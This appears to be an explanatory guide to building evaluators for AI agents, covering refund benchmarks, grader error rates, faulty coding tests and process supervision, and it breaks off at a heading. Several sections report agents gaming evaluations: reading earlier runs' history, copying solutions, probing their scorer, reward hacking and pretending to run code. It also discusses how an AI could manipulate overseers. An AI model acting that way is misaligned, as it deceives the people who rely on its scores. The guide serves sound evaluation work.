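# How to design evaluators for AI agent behaviour

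## What an evaluator does and how it can be wrong

An AI agent is an AI system, today usually a language model with access to software tools, that pursues a task over many steps and changes its surroundings. It might repair a program, book a flight or deal with a shop's customers. An evaluator is the procedure that decides whether the agent did well. It can be a test script, a review of the log by a person or a second language model, or, often, a mixture. Companies use the verdicts to report how good an agent is, to pick the version they release and to train the next one, so a mistake in the evaluator can end up in the product.

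Evaluating an agent is harder than evaluating a chatbot's reply to one question, which a tester can compare with a reference answer. An agent also changes the environment it works in, and the text it produces may not match those changes. An early mistake can also carry over into every later step.

### Terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from the engineers who build these tests. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide published in January 2026 by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, explains it. A task is a single test with defined inputs and success criteria, and a trial, or run, is one attempt at it. Testers repeat each task because agents behave differently from one run to the next. An agent that succeeds in three out of four runs will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time (0.75³), which is a problem for a shop that wants every customer served properly.

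The trajectory is the full record of a run: messages, tool calls, tool results and any visible reasoning. The outcome is the state of the world when the run ends. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent ends a run with the message "Your flight has been booked". That message is part of the trajectory, while the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation.

Anthropic calls one piece of scoring logic a "grader", and a task can have several. The evaluator is all of a task's graders plus the rule that combines them, such as requiring every grader to pass. A judge is a person or model within the evaluator that reads evidence and gives a verdict. A script that compares two databases has no judge, though someone had to decide beforehand what the right database looks like. A score reflects both the language model and the software around it, which feeds the model inputs and carries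 out its tool calls.

### A refund under a written policy

Customer service makes a good example because the rules are on paper. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built a simulated online shop with 500 customers and 1,000 orders. A language model plays the customer. The agent has tools for reading and changing the shop's database, and a written policy to follow. Before it returns an item, the policy requires the agent to

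- identify the customer by email, or by name and postcode, even if the customer has already supplied a user ID;
- check that the shop has delivered the order;
- list the details of the return and get an explicit "yes";
- send the refund to the original payment method or to a gift card the customer already has.

The benchmark's evaluator is a script that compares the final database with the one the task's designers expect and searches the agent's messages for any facts the customer needed, such as the refund amount. The run scores 1 if both checks pass and 0 otherwise.

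In a simplified version of one of the benchmark's tasks, a customer wants to return a steel water bottle and have the $54.04 refunded to her credit card. In one run, the agent identifies her, finds the order, calls the return tool and tells her that $54.04 is on its way, without first listing the details or waiting for her to confirm. The run still scores 1 because the final state of the database is correct. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may issue a return without confirmation and still get full marks.

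In another run, the agent identifies the customer, checks the delivery, reads out the details and waits for her to confirm, all in the right order. But it has picked up the wrong item number, which belongs to a glass bottle in the same order. She says yes without looking closely, and the agent returns the bottle. It has followed every rule on the list but given the customer the wrong refund.

Both runs are realistic. Yao and colleagues read through 36 failures by GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, and found that 55% came from wrong arguments in tool calls or wrong information. For the unconfirmed refund, the evidence comes from *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026), in which a language model checked runs of three 2025 models on τ-bench against the policy and against what the agents had told the customers. Between 27% and 78% of the runs the benchmark counted as successes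 contained at least one violation, depending on the model and whether the setting was the shop or an airline. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found an even higher share for an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which broke at least one procedural rule in 48 of its 58 perfect-scoring runs on the benchmark's successor.

These figures need careful reading because a violation can be trivial. In 449 of the 723 instances that *Willful Disobedience* reports for one kind of check, the agent had only written to the customer and called a tool in the same message. The rules forbid that, but few customers would mind. Cao and colleagues disqualify a run for any violation, however minor, so the amount of what they call "corrupt success" doesn't show how much of it would trouble a shop.

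### Result, behaviour and approval

An evaluator that judges the result passes the unconfirmed refund and fails the one for the wrong bottle. An evaluator that judges behaviour, meaning what the agent did along the way, gives the opposite verdicts if the written policy is its only standard.

Many evaluators check both the result and the agent's behaviour. Anthropic's guide outlines one for a refund. It checks the result by requiring the database to show a resolved ticket and a processed refund. It checks the behaviour by requiring the trajectory to contain an identity check and a refund of no more than $100, and by having a language model read the conversation to judge whether the agent explained the resolution clearly.

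Approval is an estimate of how useful an action will be, made before anyone sees what the action leads to. The term comes from *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), which proposes approval as a training signal and defines it as an overseer's estimate of how far an action has improved the agent's future prospects. The overseer may be a person or a model and may take a long time over the estimate, but must not base it on direct observation of the action's consequences.

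In the first refund, when the agent is about to call the return tool, a judge of approval sees only the conversation so far and the proposed call. The customer has confirmed nothing, so the judge marks the step down, and the mark stands even though the refund turns out to be the one she wanted. A judge of behaviour, who reads the whole trajectory afterwards, may well object to the same step, but also knows the outcome. In the wrong-bottle case, approval helps only if the judge compares the item number with the order before the call goes through. A judge who sees only that the conversation is orderly will approve every step.

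### What people do with the verdict

The simplest use of an evaluator is to measure how well an agent performs. For example, a shop may want to know how often its agent handles refunds correctly before letting it serve real customers. Anthropic distinguishes capability tests from regression tests. Capability tests should start with a low pass rate, which leaves room to improve. The agent should pass nearly all regression tests, and a drop in that pass rate means that something has broken.

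Teams also use verdicts to choose between versions of an agent. When a team rewrites the agent's instructions or a new model comes out, the team runs the old and new versions on the same tasks. The exact success rate of either version matters less than which one does better.

In training, the evaluator's verdict becomes a reward, a number that the training process pushes the agent to raise. Unlike measurement, which leaves the agent unchanged, training shifts the agent's behaviour towards whatever the evaluator passes, including behaviour it passes by mistake.

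### Counting the errors

Suppose the shop runs its agent 200 times. Careful reviewers establish that 120 runs succeeded and 80 failed. The shop's evaluator, without access to the reviewers' answers, passes 108 of the successful runs and 20 of the failed ones.

| | Evaluator passes | Evaluator fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run succeeded | 108 | 12 | 120 |
| Run failed | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Total | 128 | 72 | 200 |

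The evaluator rejected 12 of the 120 good runs, so its false rejection rate is 12/120, or 10%. It accepted 20 of the 80 bad runs, so its false acceptance rate is 20/80, or 25%. If both were divided by all 200 runs, the rates would depend on how often the agent succeeds as well as on how good the evaluator is.

The Youden index, usually written J, puts the two rates into one number. It is the acceptance rate on successful runs minus the acceptance rate on failed runs:

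J = 108/120 − 20/80 = 0.90 − 0.25 = 0.65

A perfect evaluator has an index of 1. One that passes the same share of bad runs as of good runs has an index of 0, whatever that share is, and a negative index means that it passes a larger share of the bad runs. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) argues that the index is the right measure for choosing a judge because it does not change with the mix of good and bad runs. Plain accuracy depends on that mix. The shop's evaluator gives the correct verdict on 168 of 200 runs, or 84%. If the agent improved until 180 of 200 runs succeeded, a script that passed everything would be 90% accurate, while the shop's evaluator, with the same error rates, would be only 88.5% accurate. The index would still be 0 for the script and 0.65 for the evaluator.

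The judged success rate is 128/200, or 64%, against a true rate of 60%. Collot and colleagues give the general relation. If x is the true success rate, then

judged rate = (acceptance rate on successes) × x + (acceptance rate on failures) × (1 − x)

which for the shop is 0.90 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.64. The 4-point gap looks harmless, but it is small only because the 12 false rejections cancel most of the 20 false acceptances. The evaluator was wrong about 32 runs. Nor does the gap stay at 4 points when the agent changes. With the same error rates, an agent that succeeds 10% of the time would appear to succeed 31.5% of the time, and one that succeeds 90% of the time would get 83.5%. So the evaluator flatters weak agents and understates strong ones. Someone who knows the two error rates can run the formula backwards and recover the true rate, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*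 (2025) recommends.

All this assumes that the reviewers were right, but they make mistakes too. Their verdicts are the reference labels, the answers that count as correct when somebody tests an evaluator. Reviewers also need to have decided what success means. If a run only has to end with the right database, the evaluator was right to pass the unconfirmed refund, which belongs in the top row of the table. If the agent must also follow the policy, that pass is a false acceptance and the run belongs in the second row. The definition can greatly change the measured success rate. In the shop tasks, Cao and colleagues put GPT-5's success rate at 79% by the benchmark's own standard and at 58% once they also required a clean procedure.

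### What each error costs

The direction of the error matters for measurement. A false acceptance hides a failure that customers will meet later, which may matter a great deal to a shop that pays out real money. A false rejection makes the agent look worse than it is, and may delay a release or send engineers looking for a fault that does not exist. For example, the policy allows a refund to go to an existing gift card, so if the task's designers expected the credit card and the simulated customer chooses the gift card, the database comparison fails a correct run. Yao and colleagues repeatedly rewrote the simulated customers' instructions to rule out such ambiguities.

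When the team compares two versions, an error that affects both alike does less harm. The formula implies that the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by J, so a new version that is 10 points better will appear 6.5 points better. It will still come out ahead, but the smaller difference is harder to tell from chance.

That holds only if the error rates are the same for both versions, and they may not be. Suppose the old version tends to end its failed runs with a cheerful confirmation of success that can mislead the evaluator, while the new one reports that something went wrong. The new version succeeds 65% of the time and the old one 60%, but the evaluator accepts only 10% of the new version's failures, compared with 25% of the old version's. The new version's judged success rate is then 62%, below the old version's 64%.

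Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this kind of instability in practice. On biology questions from a standard benchmark, the same language-model judge had an index of 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on another's. In one comparison, correcting the scores on the assumption that the judge had the same error rates for both models confidently favoured the wrong model. The same arithmetic applies to agent runs, although the experiment tested answers to exam questions.

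False acceptances matter most when an evaluator is used for training. If errors are random, the index J roughly predicts the result. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives that a model improves when J is above 0, stays the same at 0 and gets worse below 0, and confirms this on programming tasks with artificial errors. When J is above 0, a lower value mainly slows the improvement. But errors are seldom purely random. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, concludes that the most important factor is whether the model can learn to trigger the error. The shop's 20 false acceptances might be unrelated, but if they share a feature, such as that cheerful confirmation, training will make the feature more common until the 25% measured beforehand no longer describes the evaluator. Most of the survey's evidence comes from mathematics and programming, so the effect may be stronger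 or weaker for agents that deal with customers.

Farquhar and colleagues use "reward hacking" to mean achieving a high reward in a way the system's designer would not want if they understood it. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) sorts the cases into two overlapping groups. In the first, the scoring is flawed, as when a cheerful confirmation earns a pass. In the second, the environment has a loophole, as when an agent can edit the shop's database without using the return tool.

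## Checking the result: tests and final states

The best argument for judging an agent by its result is that it leaves the agent free to choose how to get there. A customer who wants $54.04 back on her credit card does not care which tool the agent called first. In its guide, Anthropic says that designers often begin by requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls, but these tests fail good runs because agents regularly find valid approaches that nobody planned for. Anthropic says it is often better to grade what the agent produced than the path it took.

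Ordinary code can also do much of the checking. A script that reads a database is fast, cheap and easy to debug, and it returns the same result for the same data, so a team can run it after every change to the agent. The result doesn't depend on whether the agent reports success.

These advantages matter little if the script checks the wrong thing, and many scripts do. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) assessed ten popular benchmarks. In seven, a pass did not reliably mean the agent had completed the task. Seven of the ten also had faulty tasks, which an agent could pass without the skill being tested or could not pass even with it.

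### Building the check for a refund

Designing a check starts with writing the pass condition in plain words. Anthropic's standard is that two experts, working separately, should reach the same verdict on the same run. The task description should also make clear everything the check requires. An audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of technical command-line tasks, found that a task could fall short of this by asking for a script without saying where to save it, when the tests checked only one location.

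For the steel water bottle in the earlier example, the condition might be: "The database records the return of the steel bottle and a refund of $54.04 to the card the customer paid with, and nothing else has changed." The customer asked for the refund to go to her card, so a refund to a gift card fails. If the task left the choice open, a refund to either would have to pass. The policy also requires an explicit "yes", which needs a separate check on behaviour.

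Next, the designer solves the task once, by hand or with a script, to produce a reference solution. For the refund, the designer copies the shop's database, makes the correct return in the copy and saves the result as the expected final state. The reference solution must pass the check. If it fails, either the task or the check is wrong. According to Anthropic, the task is also usually broken when a leading model fails it 100 times out of 100.

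The comparison has to check both what should have changed and what should not. In the refund example, the script confirms the returned item, the amount and the payment method, and that the glass bottle, the customer's address and the other 999 orders are unchanged. Comparing the whole database covers both, but the designer then has to exclude any field that can vary harmlessly, such as the time of the return. Zhu and colleagues add that the expected state should be complex enough that an agent is unlikely to reach it through a random or trivial change.

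The designer then runs the check on an agent that does nothing. In the refund task the database stays as it was, so the run should fail. But if the customer wants to return something that the shop has not delivered yet, the agent should refuse. The correct final state is then the unchanged database, so an agent that never replies passes. One remedy is to require the agent to tell the customer why it cannot accept the return. Another is to add a matching task in which the item has arrived, so that an agent that always refuses fails one of the two tasks. More generally, Anthropic recommends testing both cases where a behaviour should occur and cases where it should not.

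The last trial uses a correct solution that looks different from the reference. The agent might find the customer by name and postcode instead of email, or open the wrong order before the right one. Neither affects the final database, so the verdict should stay the same. Checks on text need more care, because a script that searches the agent's messages for "$54.04" will fail an agent that writes "54.04 dollars" and pass one that writes "I cannot refund the $54.04". Under the checklist by Zhu and colleagues, designers should allow for equivalent wording and negation.

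For the refund, a small set of trial runs would look like this:

| Trial run | Correct verdict |
|---|---|
| Reference solution | Pass |
| Agent does nothing | Fail |
| Agent opens another order first, then makes the right return | Pass |
| Agent returns the glass bottle | Fail |
| Agent returns the steel bottle and also changes the customer's address | Fail |

Each run should start from a clean copy of the environment. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history left by earlier runs. The environment also has to stay the same over time. Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of the 46 browser tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, no longer worked because the live websites had changed. This lowered one agent's measured success rate by 28 percentage points.

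The agent must not have access to the check. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, did not fully separate agents from its tests, and Zhu and colleagues showed that an agent could score 100% without doing any of the jobs. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) describes a stricter arrangement for agents that try to improve on published machine-learning results. A separate agent computes each score using standard scoring code, not code written by the agent under evaluation, and test data that the evaluated agent cannot see. The designers first ran agents on the original research code, which exposed shortcuts that the final set-up blocks.

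### Tests that reject correct work

The last trial in the table can be hard to pass in programming. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. The agent receives a description of a bug and the code from before it was fixed. Two sets of hidden tests then check the agent's changes to the code, called a patch. The first set fails on the original code and should pass once the bug is fixed, while the second should pass both before and after. The project's developers had already fixed each bug, and the tests come from their fix. Every problem therefore has a reference solution, but the tests may require details that other correct fixes lack.

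OpenAI built the benchmark in 2024 to remove such problems. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 candidates, and OpenAI kept 500. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated that 5–10% of the 500 were still flawed.

*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a February 2026 audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem. They found that 59.4% of the problems were extremely difficult or impossible, even for a very capable model or person, because of faults in the tests or the description.

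In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular implementation. For example, the tests for one problem from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description. An agent that writes the same function under another name fails before the tests check what the function does. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the description left out. For example, one repair to the mathematics library SymPy fixed three faults, and its tests checked all three, but the benchmark's description mentioned only one. Models often fixed that one correctly and still failed.

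OpenAI picked problems that a strong model kept failing, and faulty tests should be more common among these, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. But even if the 362 problems it did not pick are all sound, 82 of the 500, or about 16%, have faulty tests. That is well above Epoch AI's estimate. If no model could pass those 82, the highest possible score would be about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which would leave almost no room to measure further progress.

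Some models do pass problems of this kind, but a pass is better evidence of memory than of programming skill. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI had classed as almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not explicitly ask for, and the model's visible reasoning included a reference to the software version that had introduced it. OpenAI concluded that the model had seen information about the fix during training.

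OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark with longer and more realistic tasks, but later withdrew that recommendation. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks by running the tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. This process classed 200 tasks (27.4%) as broken. Engineers who reviewed the same tasks in groups of five put the number at 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

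*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a separate audit by one author on the forum LessWrong, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15–24%. OpenAI's counts were higher partly because they included tasks whose tests were too loose and accepted incomplete work, which makes a task easier, not unsolvable. OpenAI's engineers judged loose tests to be the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, while its AI-assisted review put that share at 4.1%. Without those tasks, both of OpenAI's counts fall to roughly 23–25%, near the top of the audit's range.

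Leading models had reached a pass rate of 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro. If only 66–73% of the tasks are sound, at least 8 to 14 points of that score must come from broken ones. Loose tests explain some of these passes, and copying may explain others. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' version histories. A benchmark with many overly strict tests can therefore still overstate an agent's ability.

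### Checks that accept bad work

The shop benchmark from the previous section, τ-bench, also has a set of airline tasks. In 38% of them, the customer asks for something the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The check passes any run of these tasks that leaves the database unchanged, so an agent that returns empty replies scores 38%. Zhu and colleagues note that an agent based on GPT-4o scored only 35%. Only 6% of the shop tasks have the same weakness, so the do-nothing score needs to be measured separately for each set of tasks. Publishing it next to an agent's result lets readers see how much better the agent did than one that does nothing.

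A check can also be too loose because it tries too few cases. For example, KernelBench, which evaluates short programs that run on graphics processors, feeds each program random numbers but always in the same shape. Zhu and colleagues estimate that the benchmark overstates the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points, since many would fail on inputs of another shape or layout.

They also showed that a designer can find such faults before releasing a benchmark. While revising CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, they ran trial attempts and noticed that agents always succeeded at one type of task. This suggested an error in the check, and fixing it lowered success rates by 10%. All their changes to the benchmark together removed an overestimate of 33 percentage points.

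For code, the most realistic comparison is with the judgment of maintainers, the developers who decide whether a change goes into the software. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, made this comparison in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). It recruited four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 patches by five AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

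The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years earlier, and approved 68% of them. METR therefore divided the models' approval rates by 68%, so a model with 34% approval would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. On average, the models' success rate was 24 percentage points lower under maintainer review than under the tests. The result was similar when METR counted every patch that maintainers considered more than 80% of the way to being acceptable, so the gap was not just due to minor flaws.

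The pass condition determines how many of these rejections count as false acceptances by the tests. Some patches did not fix the fault or broke other code, so the tests should have failed them under any reasonable condition. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. The tests were right to pass these if the condition is that the fault is gone, but wrong if it is that the project would accept the patch. An earlier analysis that Zhu and colleagues cite used the first condition and found that agents had passed without a correct patch on only 5.2% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified.

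METR does not claim that the models could not write acceptable patches. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally revise a patch after the maintainer's comments. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the style problems. The newest model in the comparison was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so later models may do better.

METR also checked whether the tests reject correct patches. Maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one problem. The apparent conflict with OpenAI's audit may come from how the samples were chosen. OpenAI looked only at problems that a strong model kept failing, while METR's sample was small and came from three projects. Tests can be fair on most problems and still be wrong on many of the hardest ones, which separate the leading models.

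### Which verdicts to check again

Having six engineers examine every verdict would be too expensive. One cheaper approach is to have language models judge the same work and then examine the cases where their verdicts differ from the test results. Li (September 2026) did this in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* for patches by 35 coding agents on SWE-bench Verified. Three language models judged whether each patch worked, given only the problem and the patch. These judges make many mistakes, so Li used another model, GPT-5.5, to adjudicate 489 of the patches. It was given the problem, the developers' repair, the tests and the agent's patch, but not the test results or the judges' verdicts.

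| Test result | Judges' verdict | Adjudicator disputed the test result |
|---|---|---|
| Fail | Most accepted the patch | 41 of 175 (23.4%) |
| Pass | Most rejected the patch | 86 of 175 (49.1%) |
| Fail | All rejected the patch | 2 of 69 (2.9%) |
| Pass | All accepted the patch | 2 of 70 (2.9%) |

The adjudicator disputed far more of the test results when the judges had disagreed with the tests. In 18 of the 41 disputed failures, it noted that the tests might require more than the problem description did, the same fault OpenAI's engineers had found. A shop could therefore have a person first read the runs where its script and a language model give different verdicts.

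The table does not give the tests' error rate, because Li deliberately took up to five patches per agent from each of the two groups with disagreement and only up to two from each of the others. Disagreements may therefore be much more common in the sample than among all patches, so an average of the four percentages would be meaningless.

The adjudicator can also be wrong, because it is a language model like the judges and may share their biases. If it does, it would side with them against the tests too often. It also saw the developers' repair, which may have made it suspicious of patches that took another approach. The 49.1% in particular rests on a model's criticism of code that had passed every test, and only better tests or an independent engineer could show whether that criticism was justified. Li has prepared all 489 patches for two human reviewers, but neither had given a verdict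 when the paper appeared. Until they do, the percentages can guide a search for errors in the tests but can't be used to estimate how many there are.

### How the scoring rule changes the result

Small decisions about what to count as correct can change a score substantially. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers. A researcher then found that the check rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some results varied randomly and could not be reproduced exactly. With these problems fixed and less restrictive software around the model, the score rose to 95%. Some of that 53-point increase may come from the new software rather than these fixes.

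Anthropic also describes tasks in one of METR's test sets that asked agents to reach a stated score, while the check required them to exceed it. An agent that followed the instructions and stopped at that score would fail, while one that ignored them and kept going could pass. The reference solution should catch this error if the designer also stops at the stated score.

A team also has to decide how to treat runs in which the agent cheated. METR's main measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how METR counted cheating.

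How to score a cheating run depends on what the score is for. A company that wants to know how much usable work it will get should count the run as a failure. That may be too harsh for estimating what the model is capable of, because the model might have solved the task honestly if the shortcut had not been there. But counting the run as a success may be too lenient, since finding a shortcut does not show that the model could have done the task. A single published number does not show how much the result depends on this choice, so METR's three figures are more informative together than any one alone.

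Cheating may also go beyond taking an available shortcut. In August 2026, METR reported on an incident in which agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how their scorer worked. The final state often does not reveal cheating, because a copied solution can leave the same files as an honest one. *Automating ML for Science* therefore adds an auditing agent, validated against human judgement, that reads every trajectory for signs of gaming.

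## Judging the behaviour: criteria for what the agent did along the way

A correct final state can hide faults other than cheating. Suppose the agent in the shop opens a stranger's order while looking for the steel bottle and reads out the stranger's address. It then makes the right return, and the database ends up as the designer expected. Only the trajectory shows that the agent leaked the stranger's personal details.

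Some results arrive too late to help people decide whether to rely on an agent's answer. If a government asks an agent about the effects of a vaccine policy over twenty years, it has to make that decision before it can check the answer against what happened. In the meantime, it can look at which evidence the agent gathered and how the agent used it.

A good result can also be luck. An agent that sends refunds without checking who is asking will get most of them right, because most requests come from real customers. A result check would find the fault if the designer thought to include a few fraudsters in the test tasks. A check that the agent looked up the customer finds it in every run.

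### The argument for supervising process

Stuhlmüller and Byun (2022), of the research organisation Ought, argue more broadly for looking at process. They place AI systems on a spectrum from outcome-based, where developers train the whole system on its final results, to process-based, where developers break a task into steps that people can understand, and supervise those steps directly. They compare the process-based approach to building the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it.

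One example is a review of whether iron supplements would help a particular person. The system clarifies the question, searches for papers, discards any that are irrelevant, badly controlled or likely to be biased, and summarises the rest. A supervisor can check each of these steps, even though nobody can look up the right answer at the end.

They prefer process for two main reasons. In the short term, judging process lets people use AI for work such as long-range forecasting and policy, where outcomes are expensive or impossible to collect. In the long term, they expect capable systems trained on an outcome measure to turn to reward hacking, for example by compromising the sensors behind the measure. They also worry that outcome-based training is hard to reverse, because the parts of a system lose their separate meaning once developers tune them all to one overall number. But they concede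 that in vision and language, systems trained as a whole have already beaten more structured ones.

Byrnes, in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* (2023), objects that the steps a supervisor sees are themselves outcomes. In his example, an AI is asked to find a way of making cheaper lidar, a laser sensor for cars. The AI thinks, prints a first step, which is to list the existing technical approaches, then thinks again and prints the next. Each printed step is the result of thinking that nobody has seen, and the AI might have spent that time working out how to manipulate whoever reads the next line. Byrnes calls it a hope, not a plan, that the printed steps are the only process that matters.

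The objection is weaker if the system does little hidden thinking between steps. Byrnes grants that Stuhlmüller and Byun may have intended such a limit, and they do recommend restricting computation that people cannot interpret. But he doubts that a tightly limited system could do much useful work.

For an evaluator, the objection applies to conclusions about why an agent acted, but not to the record of what it did. If the agent called the return tool before the customer said "yes", it broke the rule whatever it was thinking. But an orderly trajectory is weak evidence of what the agent was trying to do or how it would behave in a different situation. Criteria should therefore rely on tool calls and their results where possible. The message "I have checked that your order was delivered" should count only if the agent opened the order.

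### Five kinds of criteria

The strictest criterion is an exact match to a reference sequence. The designer records one good run and requires the agent to make the same tool calls in the same order. This catches every step that the agent skips, adds or moves, and a short script can make the comparison. But it fails valid runs that take another route, and someone has to record a new reference run whenever the shop changes its tools. Exact matching suits procedures where any deviation is an error. In the refund task, the order of only a few steps matters, such as getting the "yes" before making the return.

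Forbidding specific actions leaves the agent much freer. "Never send a refund to a card the customer did not pay with" rules out one harm and allows any approach that avoids it. A script can easily detect a breach by checking the tool call's arguments, and the shop could even build the ban into the tool. But a ban catches only what the designer thought of, and an agent that does nothing breaks no bans. Bans can also penalise the agent for accidents. If a customer mistypes her order number, the agent may open a stranger's order through no fault of its own, which would break a ban on opening other people's orders. A ban on disclosing other people's details would allow for such accidents.

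Required milestones are things the agent must do during the run, such as looking up the customer or checking that the order has arrived. They catch skipped steps, including those that did no harm this time. However, a designer can mistakenly require a particular method when only the purpose matters. For example, an agent that saw the delivery status while searching for the order will fail a milestone that requires a separate check. Milestones also take more work to write than bans, because they depend on the task and have to be chosen by somebody who knows the work.

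Some qualities, such as how clearly the agent explained a refusal, do not correspond to any single action. For these, a judge reads the conversation and picks a grade from a rubric that describes poor, adequate and good explanations. This method can catch rudeness and confusion that no script would find. But judges can also mark the agent down for a style they merely dislike, and two judges may well disagree about whether an explanation was adequate or good. The team has to pay for a judge to read every run and check that different judges give similar grades.

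Approving each step before anyone sees its effects usually takes the most work. It can prevent a harmful action, but the judge needs nearly as much information about the task as the agent has. Byrnes imagines that an AI designing an aeroplane proposes to ask the bolt supplier what temperature it tempers its steel at. That might be an excellent question or a waste of time, and an auditor who hasn't followed the design can't tell which. In the extreme case, the auditor would have to redo much of the project. Byrnes is writing about AI systems trained on such approvals, but a judge who only evaluates the agent has the same problem. The refund task is easier to judge because it requires only the policy, the conversation and the order. Even there, the shop might require approval only for calls that move money.

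A shop can draw its criteria from a written policy, but many other tasks have no such policy. Dong, Sampath and colleagues (2025), in *From Correctness to Collaboration*, studied instructions that software engineers had already written for a coding agent. They collected 91 files of rules, each from a different project at one technology company, and identified 15 behaviours that the engineers wanted. Many of these concern how the agent works more than the code it produces. For example, the agent should learn about the project before acting, test its work before finishing, leave unrelated code alone and ask for help when it is stuck.

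These rules are a good source of criteria because users cared enough to write them down. However, people seldom write rules about what the agent already does well, so the list may omit important behaviour that is currently reliable. Some behaviours also conflict. The engineers want the agent to infer missing information from context but also to ask for clarification, so a criterion has to specify when each is appropriate. The balance may depend on the work, since someone building a quick prototype may not want the procedures that suit a large existing product.

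### A compliance score

Gritta, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems*, turned milestones into a score. They published it at EACL, a conference on computational linguistics, and tested it on agents that research questions on the web. It targets four kinds of error:

- skipping steps, such as reading only the abstract when the task requires the whole paper;
- using inaccurate information, such as recalling an outdated fact without checking it;
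- hallucinating actions, such as pretending to run a piece of code;
- reasoning badly, such as multiplying by the wrong number.

An agent can make such errors and still reach the right answer. To find them, a person writes a list of yes-or-no questions for each task, and a language model answers them after reading the whole trajectory. The compliance score is the percentage of "yes" answers. A weighted version deducts more for failures on the steps the designer considers most important. Gritta and colleagues also try to keep the questions independent, so that an agent that opens the wrong website early can still earn credit for later steps.

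One of their tasks concerns a Formula 1 race in which the driver Kimi Räikkönen told his team to leave him alone. The agent has to find the next race and add up the points scored there by drivers older than 28. The checklist has twelve questions about the process. An agent based on GPT-4.1 gave the right answer but added the points without using a code tool, and its weighted score was 84 out of 100. One based on GPT-4.1-mini followed the steps carefully and scored 97, but it made a mistake about the drivers and got the answer wrong. A third agent, based on o3-mini, skipped the race calendar, chose the wrong race and pretended to run code. It scored 25.

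The first two scores depend heavily on the weights. Gritta and colleagues penalised missing tool calls more than faulty reasoning, so the agent that added five numbers without a calculator scored lower than the agent that gave the wrong answer. This weighting may be sensible in a hospital or a bank where every calculation must leave a record, but it is hard to defend for a question about motor racing. Gritta and colleagues leave the weights to experts in each field and say that no single set suits every risk.

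The full test covered 15 tasks from GAIA, a public benchmark for AI assistants, and five new tasks whose answers could not have leaked onto the internet. The compliance figures below are weighted.

| Agent | GAIA: compliance | GAIA: correct answers | New tasks: compliance | New tasks: correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.6 | 8 of 15 | 79.8 | 4 of 5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 70.2 | 5 of 15 | 79.6 | 3 of 5 |
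| o3-mini | 44.3 | 6 of 15 | 39.7 | 2 of 5 |

On the GAIA tasks, o3-mini answered one more question correctly than GPT-4.1-mini, but its compliance was 26 points lower. The compliance score separated two agents with similar results. Shortcuts may explain some of o3-mini's correct answers, because Gritta and colleagues saw agents retrieve leaked GAIA answers instead of doing the research. Twenty tasks and three models are too few to show that an agent with higher compliance would cause fewer problems in real use. The score also partly measures results, since one question in the racing checklist is whether the agent named the right five drivers, which is an intermediate result.

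Precise questions made the scoring consistent. As the judge, GPT-4.1 gave the same answers as human annotators 95.6% of the time on the GAIA tasks and 98.1% on the new ones. Gritta and colleagues also observed informally that the judges' answers varied more when a question was ambiguous.

The method has drawbacks. The 20 tasks needed 133 questions, and Gritta and colleagues do not think a model can yet write them without an expert. The judge also has a lot to read. GPT-4.1-mini's run in the racing task was 750,000 tokens long (tokens are the short pieces of text that language models process). An agent can also sometimes satisfy a question about tool use with a pointless call, which even the best judges may miss.

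### A rubric for the refund

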